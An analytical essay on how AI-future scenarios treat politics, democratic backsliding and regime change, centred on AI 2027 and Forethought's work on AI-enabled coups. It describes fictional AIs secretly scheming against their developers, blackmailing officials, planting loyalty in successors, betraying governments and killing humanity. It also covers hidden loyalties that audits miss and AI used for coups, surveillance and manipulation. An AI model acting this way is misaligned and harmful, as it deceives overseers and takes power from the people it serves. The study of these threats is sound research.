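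Cass-Beggs and da Mota come closest to describing a human takeover. Their fastest scenarios involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks. In "Hyperpower", a single company or government has an ASI that obeys it. A faction inside that organization could use the system to disable rivals, escape all checks and rule indefinitely, a form of lock-in. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that existing safeguards would hold even in the best-established constitutional democracies. They suggest placing such a system under an international body that includes rival military powers, so that each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it.

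"Hypercompetition", in which several actors have an ASI, comes in two versions. In one, private companies own the systems and may end up controlling some governments. In the other, the American and Chinese executives each control an ASI through the military, with "the same level of oversight and balance of powers" as before. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario's premise that anyone with an ASI is effectively omnipotent over anyone without one, since Congress and the courts would not have one. A foreign rival's ASI might deter an American president from attacking that rival, but it would not obviously protect American judges. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list tyranny among the risks of Hypercompetition, but in this version they assume it does not occur.

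### Why authors hold politics fixed

None of these authors fully explains why they hold the political order fixed. One likely motive is neutrality towards clients. The OECD belongs to its member governments, including the United States, so a paper written for it that described the end of American democracy would be describing one of its own members. Even without such a scenario, the paper by Hobbs and colleagues carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

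Neutrality explains less about the other sets. RAND funded the work of Pavel and colleagues from supporters' gifts and its own operating income, so they had no government client to offend, although RAND does promise to be nonpartisan. Cass-Beggs and da Mota worked with the Canadian government and still wrote about tyranny in established democracies, without naming a party or a politician. Neutrality is a weak reason to leave out a breakdown, though it is a good reason to write about one carefully.

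A more serious concern is that the set of combinations could become too large to manage. Each yes-or-no parameter doubles the number of combinations, so adding one for the American regime and one for the Chinese would take the CFG set from 512 to 2,048. The researchers ended up with only ten endings, so most of the extra work would be deciding which combinations to discard.

The CFG team could have included regime type in its model. A better version of the argument against including it is that regime type fails the team's test of causal independence, because AI and the regime may each change the other. But the nine parameters that passed the test are not fully independent either. The team threw out every combination with a US-China arms race but no automated AI research, on the grounds that the race would not happen without automated research.

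Authors could also argue that regimes rarely change within the few years their stories cover. The scenarios of Cass-Beggs and da Mota, Hobbs and colleagues, and GO-Science all look ahead to 2030. The CFG endings stop between 2028 and 2032, apart from an epilogue that reaches 2196. Large one-year falls on V-Dem's liberal index have been very rare, which gives this argument some support. But the United States had one between 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were finishing the CFG and RAND sets. Although the size of that fall is open to dispute, an author writing now has to choose how democratic the United States is when the story starts, and that choice matters even if the regime doesn't change afterwards. And if superintelligence can arrive within five years in a story, it is hard to argue that five years is too short for a regime to change.

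The last reason is that Pavel and colleagues mostly interviewed AI experts. They warn that their scenarios may therefore overemphasize technical matters and reproduce any blind spots those experts had. This is the best-documented of the four reasons, but it is incomplete, because some interviewees did worry that concentrating power in a few states or companies could threaten democracy. That concern appears in an appendix but did not become an axis of the scenarios. Interviewing a few scholars of democratic backsliding would help, as would asking interviewees directly who might govern the United States when AGI arrives.

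The scenario sets also involve many of the same people. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Cass-Beggs, da Mota, Hobbs and Docherty for advice on its scenarios, as well as two people who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027 and a RAND official whom Pavel and colleagues also thank. These experts may be right to leave the political order in the background, but their agreement is closer to one judgment than to several independent ones.

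## How does the AI 2027 scenario write domestic politics?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives domestic politics far more space than any of those sets. The scenario has had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at almost everything. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, which names its systems Agent-1 to Agent-5, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The story splits into two endings at a single committee vote.

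### From a leaked memo to a 6–4 vote

In the scenario's January 2027, about 250 people know what OpenBrain's newest system can do, not counting Chinese spies. Two hundred work for the company, and the other fifty are executive branch officials from the White House, the defence and energy departments, and two federal agencies that deal with AI safety and cybersecurity. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because only the executive could still stop it. A footnote explains that Congress and the courts could not because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. This is the scenario's main assumption about the American regime, though it takes up only two sentences. It means that two of the checks that make a democracy liberal no longer work where AI is concerned.

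In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo about signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to The New York Times. OpenBrain was already unpopular, with a net approval rating of −35% in July, and the leak sets off a massive backlash, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, want to stop AI altogether. Congress subpoenas officials and executives, but the scenario doesn't describe the results.

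In AI 2027, the White House fears the AI, the loss of jobs and OpenBrain's growing power. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when the company's employees protest. The most powerful body in the story therefore comes from a contract amendment, without a vote in Congress, and the scenario mentions no legislators among its members.

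In AI 2027, a committee decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending, so two members changing sides is enough to determine whether humanity survives. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote partly to public pressure, but the public backlash is the same in both endings, so it cannot alone explain the different votes. Learning how much public opinion matters would require varying the backlash and letting the vote depend on it.

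### What happens to American institutions

In the race ending, an AI gains influence over the American government without overthrowing it. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the cabinet, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. It trades favours between them and blackmails an official only when it is extremely sure of not getting caught. It could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it prefers to work through existing institutions. Politics becomes friendlier and less partisan. The story skips the 2028 presidential election, presumably because the winner would take advice from the same AI. In 2030, a successor designed jointly by the American and Chinese AIs kills almost everyone.

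In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent series of systems, Safer-1 to Safer-4, but loses its lead over DeepCent as a result. To restore it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry, to close the advanced AI projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that resistance from the companies would make this "a huge political and legal nightmare", but in the scenario the rival chief executives accept token payments and a place in the new structure, so no court has to rule on the president's action.

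The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It must approve any change to the document that sets the AIs' goals, and every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs. Some members privately fantasize about taking over the world. They hold back because their allies or the AIs might betray them, and because the new systems reason in readable English. This technique for catching disloyal AIs would also make an AI's hidden loyalty to one person easier to spot.

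### The 2028 election

The vice president runs for president in 2028 and trails badly in March. By then Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, so the fairness of the election depends on disagreement among the committee's ten to twenty members. They support different candidates, and the shared logs prevent any of them from using Safer-3 in secret. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a dissatisfied member might go to the press.

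Voters do not get a fair view of the main issue, even though the campaigns have equal access. In May the public receives a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. In July the American and Chinese AIs draw up a peace treaty whose published terms are a cover for a private bargain. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, but the public hears only about the treaty, and the vice president rises sharply in the polls. The opposing candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily in November.

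The United States is still a democracy by the test that Przeworski and his colleagues use, because the governing party could have lost. But the president no longer has sole command of the country's strongest force, since the committee controls the AIs that direct a growing robot army. This change would barely affect V-Dem's electoral score. Its score for legislative constraints might fall, but only if V-Dem's experts understood what the committee does, and the vice president describes it to voters as just a group of national security experts and technocrats.

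### Surrender power or end democracy

Two appendices discuss where this arrangement leads. In the one on power grabs, once an AI-run army becomes stronger than the human one, a coup needs obedient AIs instead of willing soldiers. A leader could also seize power politically by replacing subordinates with loyal AIs and denying rivals the best strategic advice. The result might be a "superficial democracy" in which AIs fake the elections or sway voters so well that they don't need to.

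Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two ways to gain control of the AIs. An insider could secretly build in loyalty to one person, or a president or chief executive could openly claim the top of the chain of command. Open authority can also turn into secret loyalty. For example, a chief executive could order today's AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and this would probably be legal. The appendix also lists defences, such as training military AIs to obey the law and to stay out of genuine constitutional crises.

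According to the other appendix, which covers who rules in the slowdown ending after 2028, the committee cannot hold the real power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics alone. Cheap AI will help people find out who controls the country, and they will demand that control back. The committee must then either give up its power or use it to subvert or end democracy, perhaps after some members have purged others. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible.

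The committee is more likely to give up power if it is divided. A member who favours democracy could alert Congress, which could gain real influence over a divided committee but would be helpless against a united one and its AIs. Control might then spread from the committee to Congress and from Congress to the public. The committee is more likely to seize power if ambitious members prevail, or if members fear that a more open government would expose their past crimes. The AI could offer them an easy, bloodless way to take power that would probably lead to lock-in. The decisive struggle would most likely take place in 2028, out of public view.

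Whether the committee surrenders power or seizes it depends partly on what counts as seizure. The committee could try to avoid the choice by permanently denying people access to honest AI, so that they never learn enough to object, but Kokotajlo and colleagues count that as subverting democracy too. The slowdown ending already looks worrying by this standard, because the public's AI advisers answer honestly "except on certain topics" and a superintelligent surveillance system watches for crime. A summary by the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario, titles the last stage of this ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover", though it describes the results as mostly beneficial.

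### China's regime falls to a deal between AIs

The Chinese government has relied on an AI that is not loyal to it. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and offers to let Safer-4 replace the government with an American puppet state in exchange for a few extra percent of the resources in space. The offer is part of the private bargain behind the treaty.

In AI 2027, large pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030, and the Communist Party's own AIs sabotage its attempt to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then democratic elections. The American and Chinese AIs have planned all this for years. AI 2027 mentions no recession, succession crisis or split in the party, and it calls the protests surprisingly widespread without giving a cause. Autocrats have fallen before when their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd,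 but here the refusal comes from AIs that have no opinion about the regime. Similar events occur in other countries, which then join a world government under obvious American control. It is therefore unclear how much the new Chinese voters can decide for themselves.

Regime type has little to do with which governments fall in AI 2027. China's rulers fall because their AI is disloyal. With an obedient superintelligence, the Communist Party could presumably have crushed the protests. In the race ending, a disloyal AI destroys the American government too.

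### Later forecasts and scenarios

When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but their median forecasts were later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, then had a median of 2030 for AI that beats the best human programmers, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the later interview, he put the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. The group now assumes in such forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts leave out any government decision to slow it down.

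The mid-2026 update estimates that real progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, counting from publication in April 2025, the October 2027 leak would happen between January and early November 2028. Because the election date is fixed, the scandal would then break during the presidential campaign, and the committee would have little time to settle its rules before the vote.

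The same update lists two political predictions that were wrong. The largest error was the predicted rise in AI's salience to the public. The survey the group had chosen as its measure showed no rise, although AI seems to the group much more salient than a year earlier. China also had not merged its AI projects into one, which it does in the scenario. The merger matters to the Chinese plot because a single disloyal AI could hardly betray the regime if several rival companies supplied the state.

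The AI Futures Project also helped with a scenario in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. After an AI's faulty software update kills four hospital patients, Congress requires companies to submit their most advanced models for national security tests and spends $1.5 billion on safety research. When the memo leaks, the president orders OpenBrain's AI and a competitor's to test each other, and some congressional committees receive the full results. The president then shuts down Agent-4 and uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to the competitor. Competition gives the government a second source of advice and an alternative to OpenBrain, but computing power still ends up concentrated in one company under an Oversight Committee of executives and officials.

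*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a recommendation the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and each checks that the other is complying. Companies must publish how they train their AIs, and several companies in several countries reach the same level, so no small committee has a monopoly. Kokotajlo argues in the interview that Americans have a domestic reason to want such a deal. He says a president cannot use nuclear weapons to become dictator, but superintelligence would be extremely effective in internal politics, and he sees "a very real chance" that the United States would stop being a democracy.

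However, Plan A does not return control of force to elected officials. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, explains that around 2040 trustworthy AIs take over final decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. The American president and China's paramount leader keep control of everyday policy. Both regimes formally survive but do not control force, as was the case under the committee, though here the arrangement is deliberate.

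### Objections to the politics

Plan A depends on unusually good American government, and Alexander says openly that the country is wise "by narrative fiat". The team behind the plan knows that it faces a gridlocked Congress, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, and puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5% to 20%. *AI 2027* relies on good behaviour too. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe its slowdown ending as muddling through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and they stress that they are forecasting this ending, not endorsing it. That disclaimer is a fair reply to anyone who reads the ending as an argument for rule by committee.

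AI 2027 does not answer the objection that its plot underrates Congress. In October 2027, OpenBrain is deeply unpopular, a national election is a year away and many legislators want to stop AI. Yet the only law AI 2027 mentions in the slowdown ending is one to pay displaced workers. The scenario with competing companies has a more active Congress and still ends up with an Oversight Committee. This suggests that the committee does not depend on a passive legislature, although the two scenarios share too many contributors to count as independent evidence.

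A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked why the government does not simply take over the AI companies. The reader argued that if AI becomes the main election issue, candidates will compete to offer the most drastic proposal, which is a takeover. The reader also doubted that a government that feared superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands. This second argument goes too far, since a state can strictly regulate a dangerous industry without owning it.

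*AI 2027* is less open to this objection, because its president considers nationalization in February 2027, rejects it on the advice of technology executives, and adopts a softer version in November. Full nationalization would probably remove the executives from the committee and leave the president's own appointees in charge of the AIs. The committee would then lose much of the disagreement that keeps the 2028 election fair.

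## By what routes could AI itself change a regime?

A ruler depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and people to pay taxes, and any of them can refuse. *AI 2027* imagines a coup in which obedient machines take the soldiers' place, but AI might also change a regime without anyone plotting it, and some of its effects could help democracy. Support for these possibilities ranges from data on millions of Chinese government contracts to pure conjecture.

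### Seizing power without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research group Forethought, describes in detail how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design. Without such AI, plotters need help from many people. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, but only because the rest of the army did not intervene. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt a coup, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal. Forethought identifies three developments that could remove this obstacle.

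One route is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. If an army or a ministry replaced its staff with systems that put one person's orders first, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. This could happen even if the leader is not planning a coup when the government buys the systems. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want them to obey, so designers might train a military system to follow both the law and the president without settling what it should do when the two conflict. Settling that is partly a real design problem, because a machine that can refuse an illegal order has to judge what is legal, and officers may reasonably not trust it to do that in a constitutional crisis.

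An AI might also appear to serve the government while being secretly loyal to someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Today an executive would struggle to arrange this without engineers noticing, but if AI systems did the engineering, the executive might not need any human accomplices. One generation of AI could then pass this secret loyalty on to the next, including systems that an army later buys. Forethought accepts that detection methods will also improve, but worries most about auditors who have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and data.

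The third development, exclusive access to the best AI, would help plotters even if the army had no robots. A few people could use it to do the planning and technical work of a huge staff without persuading anyone else to help. Supply is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Forethought expects access to narrow further as costs rise and as the leading company uses AI to speed up its own research. Access could also narrow inside companies, because employees who lose their jobs to AI also lose access to unreleased models.

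These developments would reinforce one another. For example, a president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and secretly loyal AIs could give bad advice to their master's opponents.

Forethought's argument is strongest on why coups in old democracies have been so rare. If the reason is that soldiers refuse to take part, the historical rate is weak evidence about an army of machines. The argument is less convincing on how much of the army plotters would need to control. Forethought reasons that a small automated force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded before. But those battalions won because other soldiers chose not to fight them, and human soldiers might be less willing to stand aside for robots commanded by a technology executive. A scenario author could reasonably keep the probability of a coup very low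 until autonomous weapons make up a large part of the armed forces, and raise it after that.

### Faster backsliding

Forethought also describes how non-military AI could assist democratic backsliding. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers in full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor rule against opponents while leaving allies alone. AI could also replace the officials who now delay, leak or refuse improper orders. Replacing them would be especially dangerous in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A leader with better AI than the opposition could use it to plan campaigns, find legal loopholes and weaken institutions in ways that are easy to deny.

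In one of Forethought's illustrations, a head of state cites national security to put all advanced AI development under a new agency. His party then wins landslides with the help of AI-designed messages, and his government brings selective lawsuits against opponents. He secretly arranges a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The cyberattack is a crime, but most of the earlier steps could pass as lawful and so fit Bermeo's description of executive aggrandizement. Elected leaders have taken similar steps without AI.

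AI would speed up legal erosion, which usually takes years, partly because somebody has to draft the laws, replace the judges and supervise the new officials. If AI did much of this work, a scenario author could no longer assume that five years is too short for serious backsliding. Forethought also expects AI to raise the background risk by causing job losses and creating divisive new issues, such as whether AI systems should have rights.

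### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought recommends rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and wider access to the best systems. It says AI systems should refuse to help anyone break the law or build hidden loyalties into AI. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should get their AI from several independent developers. Legislators, auditors and oversight bodies should have access to strong AI of their own.

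One objection is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could first scrap the rules. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would resist changes that left them exposed. It also thinks that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Modest obstacles might stop them, but not a determined plotter.

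A dispute in 2026 tested the point about suppliers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. Terms of service evidently matter enough for a government to fight over them. Hegseth's complaint has some democratic merit, since Amodei is not an elected official.

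The same year, President Trump kept Anthropic's Fable model off the market for a time and then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The newsletter Nonzero describes the legal basis as unclear and reports that OpenAI accepted the delay without protest. Such delays can be good for safety, but they also prolong the period in which only a few insiders can use the new capabilities.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that outside audits seldom detected hidden loyalties planted in test models, whereas checks of the training data did so reliably. Access to that data is therefore important, but companies may be reluctant to give it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that over 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily. They propose a centre, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where developers and national security agencies would share information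 about threats. The centre could help against a foreign spy, but much less against a president who controls those agencies.

Some safeguards may reduce one danger while increasing another. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar points out that audits for hidden loyalties would make a company coup harder but could also weaken companies as a check on government. The audits could stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping the ability to disable its systems if a president misused them. Officials could also abuse stricter government oversight of companies.

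### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could change a regime without anyone planning a takeover. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because people vote and protest, and partly because states cannot function without them. This dependence gets less attention because it has always existed, but AI could weaken it in several parts of the state at once.

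A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has reason to educate them and keep them productive, but it would have less reason if most of its revenue came from AI. Governments also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and have families among the people the government might mistreat. Officials and judges have discretion in how they apply the law. If AI took over more of this work, citizens would lose influence even if every system did exactly what its operators wanted.

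Governments would have good reasons to take each step. AI could make administration cheaper and more consistent, and a country that kept humans in charge of defence might fall behind its rivals. Rulers would also like AI officials because they would never build their own power bases. The result could look attractive, with less crime and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters would struggle to follow what the state was doing. Governments would find it easier than they do now to remove a civil liberty.

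Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with the usual remedy for mass unemployment, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue, so the policy would protect people from poverty while giving the government more power over them.

The argument is weak in its treatment of the vote. Pensioners have mostly stopped working and do not serve in the army, yet governments court them because they vote. Political rights can evidently survive without economic usefulness, at least for part of the population. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else. No state has ever managed without its people's labour, so history does not settle the matter. Workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several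 waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work.

When Qureshi asks why a country such as the United States would take back hard-won voting rights, Hadshar says she doesn't expect it to. She imagines parties choosing candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies, voters picking whoever promises the best handouts, and a small group deciding foreign policy and investment. Incumbents could still lose elections, so the country might look like a healthy democracy on the observable facts that Little and Meng rely on. A scenario author who tracked only regime type could miss the change.

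### What oil states show

The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. Drawing on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to stop investing in people, just as some oil states neglect schools because an educated population would not produce more oil. They suggest that one warning sign would be a rise in AI companies' share of government revenue towards the share that oil supplies in oil states. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022.

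Oil has affected countries differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that autocrats in oil states build welfare systems when they face a credible threat of revolt.

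Democracies seem to cope better with oil wealth. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it saved much of the income in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion.

Some scholars doubt that there is a general political resource curse. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that it may appear only in certain places or periods, such as the years after oil prices rose in the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. The economist Paul Krugman calls the economic version "familiar though controversial" and notes that the debate has mostly concerned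 small or poor countries.

On this evidence, a sudden flow of AI revenue would not by itself turn a strong democracy into an autocracy. The same income does more harm where institutions are already weak. The timing of backsliding therefore matters, because a country that weakened its courts and legislature shortly before an AI boom would be more like the oil states that fared badly than like Norway.

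Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so rulers have a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. AI surveillance might also remove the threat of revolt that seems to have helped ordinary people in Oman. These concerns are sensible, but the more AI differs from oil, the less the record of oil states supports their prediction. Also, many governments own their country's oil, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a state that depended on taxing a handful of companies might end up answering to them rather than ruling unchecked.

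### Surveillance and protest in China

The data on repression are better. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) investigated whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities control unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

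They first tested whether unrest leads local authorities to buy AI. For each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, they compared unrest in one quarter with public security purchases in the next, controlling for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. They then used only the part of local unrest predictable from the weather and from unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. This makes it less likely that a third factor, such as local economic growth, explains both the unrest and the purchases. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

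It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because the places that buy it tend to be the ones with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that favours protest has less effect where the authorities already own more AI:

Unrest = b₁ × AI stock + b₂ × protest weather + b₃ × AI stock × protest weather + controls

This equation has the same form as the earlier one for a moderator, with b₃ in place of d. In the main estimate, b₂ is 0.92 and b₃ is −0.23, so a one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of AI cuts the effect of the weather by about a quarter. AI combined with high-resolution cameras cuts it by half or more, while cameras alone make no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also makes no clear difference, which suggests that the effect comes from policing rather than from a generally modern local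 government.

The figure of a quarter is rough. Two of the four versions of the estimate are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly loose standard, and the authorities did not buy AI at random. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. Many of the events they counted, such as demands for material aid, would have posed little threat to the Communist Party. The study shows that AI probably reduces local unrest, but it does not show that AI makes the regime last longer.

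The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of their recruits took desk jobs. This is a small example of the substitution that Kulveit and colleagues predict. Spending on repression also helped fund better AI. Two years after winning a first public security contract that followed local unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting.

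Democracies use some of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It finds features that can serve authoritarian ends in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. Authorities pool administrative data and use it for law enforcement or political punishment, and staff neglect the human checks meant to prevent mistakes. Splitting a system among many bodies does not solve the problem, because it can leave none of them accountable. The study describes how these systems work but does not show that any of them changed a regime.

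### How AI could help democracy or unsettle an autocracy

Communication technology has helped protesters as well as governments. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media supported protest movements. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar writes that AI might also give the public more power. It could make government more transparent and direct democracy more practical, the latter by combining the preferences of millions of people. She tells Qureshi that better tools for coordination might even give majorities more power than they have ever had.

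Some research supports this hope. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, cites studies suggesting that AI can help large groups reach consensus and take part in government. It also warns about surveillance, misinformation and concentrated power. Even if AI helps citizens agree, a government that no longer needs them could ignore what they agree on. Giving capable AI to institutions that already have formal powers may be more promising. For example, a legislative committee would be harder to mislead if it could check thousands of agency documents in a day.

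Forethought's account of coups applies to dictatorships too. A ruler who replaces unreliable generals with machines becomes dependent on whoever builds and maintains those machines, which could be secretly loyal to a rival or a foreign state. Rulers might avoid relying on AI for fear that it could turn on them. A coup against an autocrat often installs another autocrat, so AI could make autocracies less stable without making them more democratic.

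AI might also block one path by which autocracies have become democracies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that South Korea and Taiwan democratized partly because their autocratic governments needed an educated workforce and so invested in their people. An autocracy that could grow rich with AI labour would have less need to make that investment and risk democratization.

### A company that never needs a coup

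A fictional scenario in Hadshar's article combines several of these routes. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

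By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its competitor Paradox AI, which together would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. The council's AIs are quietly favouring Apex, which nobody outside can detect. Citizens' own AI advisers, most of them Apex or Paradox products, defend the merger when asked about it. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but have no need to. The American economy has tripled while other countries' economies have stagnated, which would raise its share of world output from about a quarter to about half.

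| Step in the scenario | Existing evidence | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| One company pulls ahead | Three companies dominate the business market | That one of them gains a lasting lead |
| The government centralizes AI development | A congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI | That a secret council would escape control by Congress and the courts |
| AI companies replace citizens as the main taxpayers | Oil states, with important exceptions | That a rich, old democracy would become less accountable as a result |
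| AIs secretly favour one company | Outside audits often miss loyalties planted in test models | That such a loyalty could spread through government for years |
| Biased advice sways the president and the public | Very little; Hadshar calls this the least studied part | Nearly all of it |
| Nobody can reverse the outcome | None | All of it |

The last step matters most if the story is to end in lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a case for permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction fail, not just how power becomes concentrated. Hadshar's explanation is that Apex and Paradox control nearly all the information people receive. This explanation might hold once the companies have merged, but before then Paradox would have strong reason to look for bias in Apex's systems and expose it.

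The scenario also covers a period that includes a presidential election in 2032 and midterms in 2030 and 2034, but it omits all three. Rising unemployment and a secret council in charge of the economy would give an opposition candidate plenty to campaign on. A fuller version would have to show how that candidate lost, or won without changing anything.

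## How do scenarios written since 2024 treat democratic backsliding in the United States?

Hadshar's story about Apex AI begins with American courts, agencies and elections in working order, and AI then undermines them. Most AI scenarios published since Donald Trump was re-elected in November 2024 also assume that these institutions work at the start. Researchers who measure democracy think the institutions had already weakened considerably by the end of 2025, though they disagree about how much.

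### Where American democracy stands

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses V-Dem's data, does not count the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. The country is now an electoral democracy, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes, and ranks 51st of 179 countries, down from 20th. Orbán took more than four years to lower Hungary's score by as much, and Erdoğan took about ten in Turkey. Nord and colleagues argue that no modern decline has been faster, citing a 2025 comparison of the United States with other backsliding countries by McKenzie Carrier and Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment.

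Congress's checks on the president weakened most. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a century, while its score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice dropped from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. A second rating, "executive oversight", fell further, from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues present this as another measure of Congress, but V-Dem's statement on the data describes it as oversight by bodies other than the legislature. The firing of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies fits V-Dem's description.

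V-Dem's electoral index also fell, from 0.84 to 0.74, although the experts had not rescored the elections since 2024. The index also covers freedom of expression, which declined sharply. Under V-Dem's formula, the electoral decline alone would have lowered the country's liberal score from 0.75 to about 0.65, and the weaker rights and checks alone would have lowered it to about 0.66. Together they lowered it to 0.57, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62.

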